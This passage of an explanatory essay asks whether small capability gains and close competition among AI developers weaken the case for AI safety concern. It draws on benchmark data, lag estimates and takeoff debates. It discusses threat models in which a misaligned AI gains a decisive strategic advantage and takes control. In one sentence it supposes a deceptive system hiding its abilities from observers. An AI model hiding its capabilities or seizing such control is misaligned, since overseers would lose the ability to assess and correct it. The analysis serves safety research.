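# How smaller AGI capability gains and several close competitors would change the case for AI safety concern

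## The conditional claim and its two assumptions

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause large-scale harm and how people might prevent it. Its early literature dealt mostly with two hypothetical kinds of machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, and superintelligence would far exceed people in almost every intellectual task. Writers of that period often imagined one project passing quickly from AGI to superintelligence and gaining power over everyone else. In the industry that grew up in the 2020s, however, several companies sell systems of similar ability and replace them every few months. How much of the original case for concern remains if each gain in capability is small and several developers remain close competitors?

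### Sacks's argument and the replies to it

David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, thought that very little of the case for AI safety concern remained. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* covered his long X post of 9 August 2025, and the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) reprinted it in full in *David Sacks is correct*. Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had assumed the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening. The leading models clustered around similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking one another with each release, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid takeoff. Models were also specialising in areas such as coding, maths or personality, whereas the narratives had predicted that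 one model would become best at everything.

Sacks took political comfort from the competition among five American companies at the frontier, because it meant no single entity held all the power. He did not name the five, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, could not tell which he meant. The dystopia Sacks feared most was a combination of corporate and state power, and he thought several strong private firms made that harder. He also expected open models, which he said offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, to spread ability further. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI. Apart from competition, Sacks said that models still could not set their own objectives and that people had to prompt them and check their output.

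Sacks cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended. Cowen endorsed the post and found the replies to it unconvincing. He liked GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, but thought it was evidence against the extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive.

Sacks's inference depends on two assumptions besides the observation itself: that the case for concern depended on a single runaway leader, and that a coming takeoff would already be visible in the 2025 rankings. The second assumption is weak, because someone who expects ordinary competition until a system crosses some threshold will also expect close rankings beforehand. The close rankings do count against the idea that one project would pull ahead years in advance and stay ahead.

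In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) answered a broader claim he heard from Sacks and others, that everyone's models are about the same and have stopped improving. He wrote that nobody would seriously use a model from the start of that year except for esoteric purposes. He argued that GPT-5 was a leap over the original GPT-4 but felt like a small step because OpenAI and its rivals had released so many models in between. He granted that the competition was closer than expected, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each plausibly having the best model at various times. In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), Mowshowitz worried that Washington would mistake a botched product launch for stalled progress.

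This only partly answers Sacks's August post, which praised the "strong improvement" of the models. It does count against his aside that AGI was overhyped, because many small gains add up, and GPT-5 came less than two and a half years after GPT-4.

In January 2026, Sacks treated the doomer mindset as a threat to American dominance, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding. Sacks had by then given up the title of AI czar and co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He called the result "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A month later, while arguing with Anthropic's chief executive Dario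 Amodei over regulation, he wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize", as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026).

These statements are compatible with the 2025 post, which already listed helping America win the race as a benefit of competition. But they show that he values close competition among American firms and fears it from a Chinese one. The balance-of-power reasoning he took from Srinivasan makes no exception for China. If comparable models controlled by many parties protect the world from a single dominant AGI, a comparable Chinese model should help too, unless the worry has shifted from whether one system holds all the power to who holds it.

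### The picture he was rejecting

The best-known discussion of the single-project picture took place in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools can be used to improve one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents but reserves the main improvements for its own developers, and it keeps improving in private until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

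Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Then he lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without having displaced much. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones, and that a large community of builders and users usually accumulates the small ones.

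Yudkowsky thought the example missed what mattered. Human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not, which Yudkowsky attributed largely to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. An AI that designs a better AI has improved the designer, whereas a programmer with a better text editor still has the same brain. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, summarised Yudkowsky as predicting a process that would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting, and Hanson as expecting something gradual like the Industrial Revolution.

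Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the vocabulary of this dispute standard. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Bostrom reasoned that in a fast takeoff the front-runner would probably finish before any rival had properly begun, and might then hold such an advantage, creating a unipolar world, in which one actor dominates. A takeoff lasting many years would let several projects go through it side by side, and could end in a multipolar world, in which several actors hold comparable power.

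The danger in the unipolar story comes from a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If the one dominant system pursues something else, no other power is left to stop it. This is the simplest version of AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain control that people cannot take back. Bostrom treated the dominance of a single project as conditional on fast capability gains rather than assuming it outright, and he gave the multipolar case its own chapter.

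### Why gain size and the number of competitors are separate assumptions

A capability gain is the difference in ability between one leading system and the next. Some gains, called discontinuities, are far larger than the earlier trend predicted. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures discontinuities in years of past progress. If a score had been rising by five points a year and one system adds fifty, that is ten years' progress at once. AI Impacts had seen no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than the very low base rate for all technologies suggests, though it called the question open.

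Whether AI progress looks gradual depends on how it is measured. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in only a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the growth rate is the same in both years.

Small gains can also come quickly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress, which needs a sudden switch to a new mode of growth, from a fast takeoff, which needs only a single smooth but steeply accelerating curve. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. It describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value,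 and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Under the definitions used here, that is a slow takeoff made of small gains, but it still goes from a fairly familiar economy to superintelligence in about four years.

The other assumption concerns lag, the time a competitor needs to match the leader's present capability. Developers are close competitors if they can deploy comparable systems within months of one another. In 2008, Hanson separated this from gain size in a list of factors that determine how far the best competitor beats the rest. One factor is "lumpy design", the degree to which quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Another is "competitor count". With more competitors, the best exceeds the second best by less but the average by more. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it.

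A toy calculation shows how the two entries work. Suppose each project's quality is a random number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The best project beats the second best by an average of 33 points when there are two projects and 17 when there are five, though its average margin over the mean project grows from 17 points to 33. If the design is lumpier, so that quality can range from 0 to 300, the expected gap between the top two of five projects is 50 points. That is wider than the gap between two projects under the smoother design, so having more projects does not guarantee a small lead.

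The two assumptions probably tend to hold together, since rivals can copy a small improvement more easily than a large one. Hanson thought that farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions had mainly because information leaked more easily. But either assumption can hold without the other, and both can fail.

- Large gain, no close competitor. A laboratory two years ahead of everyone finds a training method that takes its system, in one month, from the level of a junior researcher to beyond any living scientist. This is the picture Sacks attacked.
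- Large gain, close competitors. Four laboratories stand level in March when one of them finds the method. An employee changes jobs, the idea travels, and by July all four have made the same leap. There are now four vastly superhuman systems, and nobody ever tested one at an intermediate level.
- Small gains, no close competitor. A government merges its country's AI companies and secures most of the world's advanced chips. Each new model is only slightly better than the last, but rivals elsewhere drop from six months behind to three years behind. The programme becomes dominant without any single release that surprised anyone. Sacks's own caveat about a market shrinking to a few players is a mild commercial relative of this.
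- Small gains, close competitors. Five companies ship slightly better models every few months and match one another's advances within a season. Their customers hand over programming, then accounting, then a good deal of management. This is Sacks's Goldilocks world carried a few years forward, and it can still contain misaligned systems.

Sacks's evidence from 2025 suggested that the fourth combination held at that time. He concludes from it that the doom narratives as a whole have failed, but this would follow only if the other three combinations could not occur and the fourth were safe.

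### Three things "the case for concern" can mean

People who say that the case for concern has weakened may mean that catastrophe is less likely, that safety work is less urgent now, or that different work is worth doing. A change in the assumptions can weaken the case in one of these senses and strengthen it in another.

It is disputed whether smaller capability gains would make a catastrophe more or less likely. *How Do Takeoff Speeds Affect the Probability of Bad Outcomes* offers an argument each way. Gradual progress could reduce the risk by letting people experiment with weaker precursors before any system is capable of causing a catastrophe. But it could also increase the risk, because researchers who advance in small steps may take each one without reassessing the danger, whereas a project with an obvious dangerous threshold, like switching on a particle collider or setting off the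 first atomic bomb, gives everyone a clear moment at which to demand a halt. The essay acknowledges that this second argument is based on very few examples.

The urgency of the concern depends more on when AGI arrives than on the shape of the capability curve. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it makes little practical difference whether one's median date for AGI is six or fifteen years away. A rise from 20% to 50% in the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years would matter much more. Such a rise remains possible even if capability gains are small and competitors are close. In the quoted passage, Greenblatt also calls takeoff speed a much more important topic than timelines when arguing the case for AI risk.

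The clearest change is in which work to prioritize. If takeoff is fast, Alexander writes, there will be little warning, so alignment theory has to be worked out beforehand, without trial and error. One actor will control the process and, if it knows how, can do everything right without lobbying anyone. If takeoff is slow, there will be time to test systems slightly below human level and win governments' support, but the outcome will depend on ordinary political and economic competition that no single actor controls. He concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should focus less on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on building the capacity to influence government and corporate policy.

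So after reading Sacks, a person might halve their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, still think AI safety work is just as urgent, and move from mathematics to policy. If they were asked whether the case for concern had weakened, a yes or no answer would not be useful.

### What slow takeoff means in Christiano's sense

The word "slow" causes further confusion, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to clear up in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing nearly 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes several years of faster growth than the world economy has ever had, followed by even faster growth.

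Christiano argues that whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a somewhat worse version earlier, with almost as much effect. Before an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in the brain had enormous consequences. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies select hard for usefulness and would not miss an easy tenfold improvement. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

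Slow takeoff therefore means more disruption before superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases, the world a year earlier looks much like today's under fast takeoff, whereas under slow takeoff AI has already remade industries and armies. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this comparison fixes a date that is itself in dispute. People who expect slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the large effects they predict also come later, counting from today. He has a point about the wording, since Christiano's claim holds only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. But the claim still contradicts the common view that slow takeoff is a milder event, because the total effect is no smaller and more of it comes while people can still respond.

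Yudkowsky also doubts that the intermediate effects would show up in economic statistics. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the roads long after the cars work, and a deceptive system may hide its abilities until hiding them no longer serves it. If he is right, output could look ordinary until very late, and growth statistics would give little warning. The world has not yet had the four-year doubling that Christiano uses as his measure, and the leapfrogging that Sacks observed in 2025 happened before the period Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

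## How large recent gains are and how close the competitors stand

Researchers can measure both the size of capability gains and the distance between competitors, though not very precisely. The most useful single measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds from AI models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch uses the results from shared benchmarks to estimate how hard each one is and place all the models on one scale. Models score higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

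### Gains on the index

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen in nearly a straight line by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, a separate measure tracked by the evaluation organisation METR. So the clearest break in the recent record is a change in the rate of progress, with no very large jump in the level at any one time.

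Thirteen reasoning models each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The median gain over the previous record was 2.3 points, about two months' progress at the current rate. The first two gains were the largest. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 added another 6.0 three months later. Even o1-mini was only about four points above the line that Epoch AI fits to models without reasoning, which is about eight months' progress at that line's slower pace.

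The largest step since then came on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a score of 174, against 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line, fitted before either model came out, predicts 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend and near the top of that interval. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they call the score "just one data point".

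Small differences between editions of the index mean little, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier edition gave Astra 166. The three-point revision since then is larger than the typical step between record holders.

### Abrupt gains on particular tasks

Scores on a single test can rise quickly, and they can depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation published it in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, the foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. On the same day, the same model scored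 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own method for managing what the model remembers.

*The Epoch Brief* for 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. Gains in cybersecurity matter more for safety. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that results on its cyber tasks were ahead of the earlier trend. In September OpenAI called Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and placed it in the Critical category, the highest in the company's own risk framework.

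How can the index rise steadily while these results leap? Much of the answer is in the curve that links the two. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve giving the score to expect from a model at each index value. The curve is flat at the bottom, where the test is too hard for almost every model, and flat again at the top, where almost every model passes. In between it can be steep. Take an invented benchmark on which a model with index value *x* scores

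score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(*x* − 165)))

and let the best model climb steadily from 155 to 170, which takes a year at 15 points a year. At the start it scores 0.7%. After four months it scores 8%, after eight months 50% and after twelve months 92%. Nothing about the underlying progress changed during the year, but someone who watched only this benchmark would have seen almost nothing for four months and then a revolution. The real ARC-AGI-3 results have roughly this shape. Opus 4.6 stands at about 155 on the index, Opus 5 at 162 and Astra at 166.

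On some tests, the jumps are an artefact of scoring. But many outcomes people care about are also all-or-nothing, so harm can arrive suddenly even when the ability behind it grows smoothly. A system that completes nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack has not broken in, and the improvement that lets it finish the tenth may be small on any general scale.

Averages also hide differences between subjects. Lee found that Astra's overall score of 166 included 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 167. Gains between models also depend on the task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a modest improvement, although Astra also took only about half as long.

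The index can mislead in the opposite direction too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A person could watch the index rise by more than 30 points over two years and still not know in which month the models would be able to replace a given worker or break into a given network.

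### Jumps in older technologies

In a 2020 study, AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in nearly forty trends from the history of technology, such as the height of buildings, the size of ships and the energy released by a kilogram of explosive. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain discontinuities.

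These numbers show that large discontinuities happen, but they are a poor guide to how often. The researchers chose many trends because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump, so a random sample of technologies would probably contain fewer jumps. The older trends have only a few data points. Some of the record-breaking technologies also had little effect. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 was much larger than any earlier ship, but it lost its owners a lot of money.

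The study is also hard to apply to AI because it measures jumps in years of progress, and AI Impacts was looking for jumps of at least ten years. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on the Epoch index would be 140 points, but GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 are only about 48 points apart. If a laboratory repeated that entire advance in a single release, it would make about three and a half years' progress at once. That would be too little to count in the study, but it would still alarm almost everyone who works on AI safety. The rarity of century-long leaps in the past is decent evidence against an equally extreme leap in AI, but in a field moving this fast, a jump far below the study's threshold could do a lot of damage.

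### Christiano's odds and his lost bet

In February 2022, Christiano put the chance of a hard takeoff, the abrupt kind Yudkowsky expects, at about 30%. He was writing about their bet on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability under 8%, and Yudkowsky over 16%. Christiano wrote that losing the bet might raise his 30% to 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that the pace of AI depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on slow, smooth scaling.

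Christiano lost his bet in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Both failed to solve the sixth problem. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of any Olympiad up to 2025, and none did.

The update he announced is about right if one treats the bet as a contest between two theories. Yudkowsky had thought the outcome roughly twice as likely as Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule the odds should shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of two, which raises a 30% chance to 46%. But this calculation assumes that the bet tested the shape of progress, and it may mostly have tested the speed. The index was rising at its usual rate that year, with o3 at 147 in April and GPT-5 at 150 in August, and a steady climb can cross a medal threshold quickly.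 Someone could therefore accept that Christiano was badly wrong about dates and still leave his 30% roughly unchanged.

Christiano's failed forecast should still worry anyone who relies on gradual progress for warning. He believed in smooth trends and looked up old Olympiad problems and medal thresholds before making his forecast, yet he was still confident that something would not happen, and it did. AI progress in mathematics has continued to exceed expectations since. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, and that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the result stands, AI took sixteen months to go from an Olympiad gold medal to helping solve perhaps the best-known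 open problem in mathematics.

### Who leads, and for how long

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took the lead, to June 2026. The median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks, and o1 stayed the longest, at 98 days.

In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, a new model took the record 17 times after GPT-4, but in eight of those cases it replaced another OpenAI model. Going by release dates, OpenAI held the record for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, which makes the contest sound more even than it was. Epoch counts any increase as a new record, and the margins were often tiny. Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's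 long lead, beat it by a third of a point, well within the measurement error.

For most of that period, one company was usually ahead, but its rivals could catch up within weeks or a few months. The second half of 2026 looks more like companies taking turns in the lead. Anthropic took the record in June, OpenAI passed it in September, and by late October Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, as Mantell and Stewart reported. Fable 5.2 went ahead in November.

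OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month. They can hardly have copied one another that quickly, so they must have been working on comparable systems at the same time. But release dates partly depend on when companies choose to publish, and a company may hold back a finished model until a rival releases one.

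Different testers also rank different models first. Fable 5.2 topped the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Two weeks later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, though they judged it bad at software engineering.

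### Turning points into months

At 15 points a year, the frontier gains 1.25 points a month, so a four-month lag equals about five points on the index. Dividing a gap in points by 1.25 gives the lag in months. The table does this for the best model that each of eight developers had released by mid-August 2026, using Epoch AI's scores.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
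|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

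By this measure, two companies were almost level at the top, and six more were four to six months behind. The clustering that Sacks pointed to in 2025 had lasted another year, and all eight developers counted as close competitors. The order can change quickly. Google's best entry in August came from its cheaper Flash line, but by October its Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February, Mantell and Stewart wrote.

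The lags in the table, given in months, are rough estimates. Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7, and Fable 5's is 159.3 to 165.8. Comparing opposite ends of these intervals gives a lag of anywhere from zero to nearly nine months, rather than about four, although either extreme is unlikely. The conversion from points to months also assumes that the follower improves as fast as the leader. A laboratory that is five points behind and gains only 10 points a year needs six months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader has gained more than seven points.

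Published estimates of the gap between the United States and China are somewhat longer than the table implies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Part of the difference comes from timing, because the measured gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model is released and then grows until the next one. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at a level that an American model had passed seven months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and the gap fell to a little over four months before it began to widen again.

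In May 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag overlaps a good deal with that of Chinese models. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model matches the top closed models from six or seven months earlier.

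Larger gains by the leader also leave its rivals further behind. Fable 5.2 beat the old record by five points, so a developer that was level with Astra on 8 November was four months behind on 9 November. Competition on this scale stays close only if each step is small. At the same rate, a single step of 15 points would put every rival a year behind, at least until one of them found out how the leader had done it.

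### Models outside the rankings

All these figures leave out models that companies have but outsiders cannot test. For example, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix bugs ahead of its public release, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) recounts. In Epoch AI's published data on the leading models, an early version of Mythos Preview has no score. In late April, Anthropic's best model with a score was nearly six points, or between four and five months, behind GPT-5.5 Pro. A reader of the ranking would have thought Anthropic was well behind, when it already had a system whose cyber abilities it considered too sensitive for ordinary release. Anthropic had better information because it tracked Mythos Preview on its own version of the index, built from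 internal and external benchmarks, as the notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe.

METR's main measure is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks cannot give reliable values above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed about 12 hours in February. Because of that limit, the tests cannot show whether the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was a third or several times as much.

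Mythos's effects were easier to see in vulnerability disclosures than in the index. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI. That count is an imperfect measure of ability, since it also depends on how hard people looked and when they chose to publish. The record on the index rose by less than one point between April and June.

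Restricted releases have since become common. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations and some enterprise customers. TecAdmin describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so the public version's results may understate what the restricted one will do for its customers.

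How long such restrictions keep an ability scarce depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by working backwards from published security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same approach failed on Chrome. This was easier than finding unknown flaws from scratch, but until recently it required a lot of expert time or special access to a frontier model. Seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone with the hardware and $1,000 could do a version of it.

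## When a lead in time becomes a lead in power

A developer that is four months ahead of its rivals has a better product for a few months. Whether it gains anything more depends on how far AI advances in that time. Bostrom compares the front-runner's lead with the length of the takeoff. If takeoff lasts six weeks and the second project is four months behind, the first project will have had superintelligence for more than two months before the second begins its takeoff. If takeoff lasts four years, both projects will be in takeoff together for 44 of the leader's 48 months.

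### The lead-and-doubling formula

Suppose that capability doubles every *T* months and that the rival trails by *L* months. The leader is then *L*/*T* doublings ahead, so

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(*L*/*T*)

If a rival is three months behind the leader and capability doubles every twelve months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.2. If capability doubles every month instead, the same three-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^3, or 8, because each month of lag is now a full doubling.

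Whatever speeds up the leader may also speed up the rival. If the lag shrinks from three months to a quarter of a month, in proportion to the doubling time, the ratio is 2^(0.25/1), which is still 1.2. So faster progress helps the leader only if lags shrink more slowly than doubling times, and most of the disagreement about front-runners is about whether lags would do so.

Bostrom's condition follows from the same formula. If takeoff consists of ten doublings in capability, roughly a thousandfold gain, a three-month lead covers all of it only when capability doubles about every nine days. At one doubling a month, takeoff lasts ten months and the rival is never behind by more than a factor of eight.

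The formula needs a unit, and capability has no natural one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each extra point multiplies it by about 2.7. The paper also estimates that gaining 6.5 points takes 2.7 times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, by five points. That makes it about 150 times as capable on the first scale, but only 2.2 times ahead in effective compute. Neither figure helps us work out what one company could do to the other.

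### Why a capability ratio is not a power ratio

Power over other people also depends on weapons, factories, money, legal authority and the number of computers available to run the AI. For example, many companies might be able to build a system that is good only at choosing targets in a nuclear war, but it would give an advantage only to a state with a large arsenal. That state might gain a great deal even from a mediocre system.

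In a direct contest, however, a modest edge can decide nearly every game. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, borrows chess's Elo ratings, in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above both Poland and the entire world of 1910. The guesses are crude, but Elo is the right kind of scale because it measures how likely each side is to win, rather than how much of something each side has.

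A short lead should turn into power soonest where software acts directly. If an AI designs a much better drone, the design threatens nobody until a factory has built the drones in quantity. If that takes two years, a rival four months behind can have its own design long before the first delivery. Breaking into computer networks requires no factory, which is one reason to watch the cyber results more closely than the general index.

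### What widens or closes a lag

A leader that keeps its discoveries to itself can combine them with everything the rest of the world publishes, while its rivals have only the published work. But the leader gives up the income it could earn by selling those discoveries. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Christiano argued that companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund further inventions, so a project that refuses to trade ends up with less money, less computing power and eventually fewer ideas than one that sells.

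This objection is weakened because a leader can often sell its technology without revealing it. A search engine company earns money from its algorithm without showing it to anyone, and AI companies mostly sell in the same way, by answering requests on their own computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue that buys chips and data for still better models, and they consider it obvious that this is already happening within individual firms. A recognised leader also finds it easier to attract talent and investment, and it can lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out.

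Selling access exposes the leader to copying. Rivals learn what is possible, and they can train their own models on the answers the leader's model gives, a method called distillation. Distillation can reproduce much of a model's behaviour without revealing how the leader trained it, so a rival can use it to get close to the leader more easily than to overtake it.

Theft has a mixed record as a way to catch up. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise anyway. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet it built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Plans are of limited use without materials and practice. But a trained AI model is a file, so anyone who steals it and has enough chips can run it the same day, although improving it still takes people who understand how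 its developers made it.

Those people can change employers, and much of the knowledge they take with them is about what failed. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to a public contest in training a small language model quickly. They had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A recruit who knows which ideas failed saves the new employer most of that effort. But recruits cannot bring a data centre with them. A rival with the same methods but a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many experiments and copies of the finished system, and building more data centres takes years. Secrets probably explain most of a lag of a few months, whereas a lag of several years is more likely to come from a shortage of chips.

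### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

Kokotajlo, a forecaster, argued against the view that gradual, widely shared progress rules out a single winner. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, then asked how much a technological lead had mattered during the original Industrial Revolution. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.

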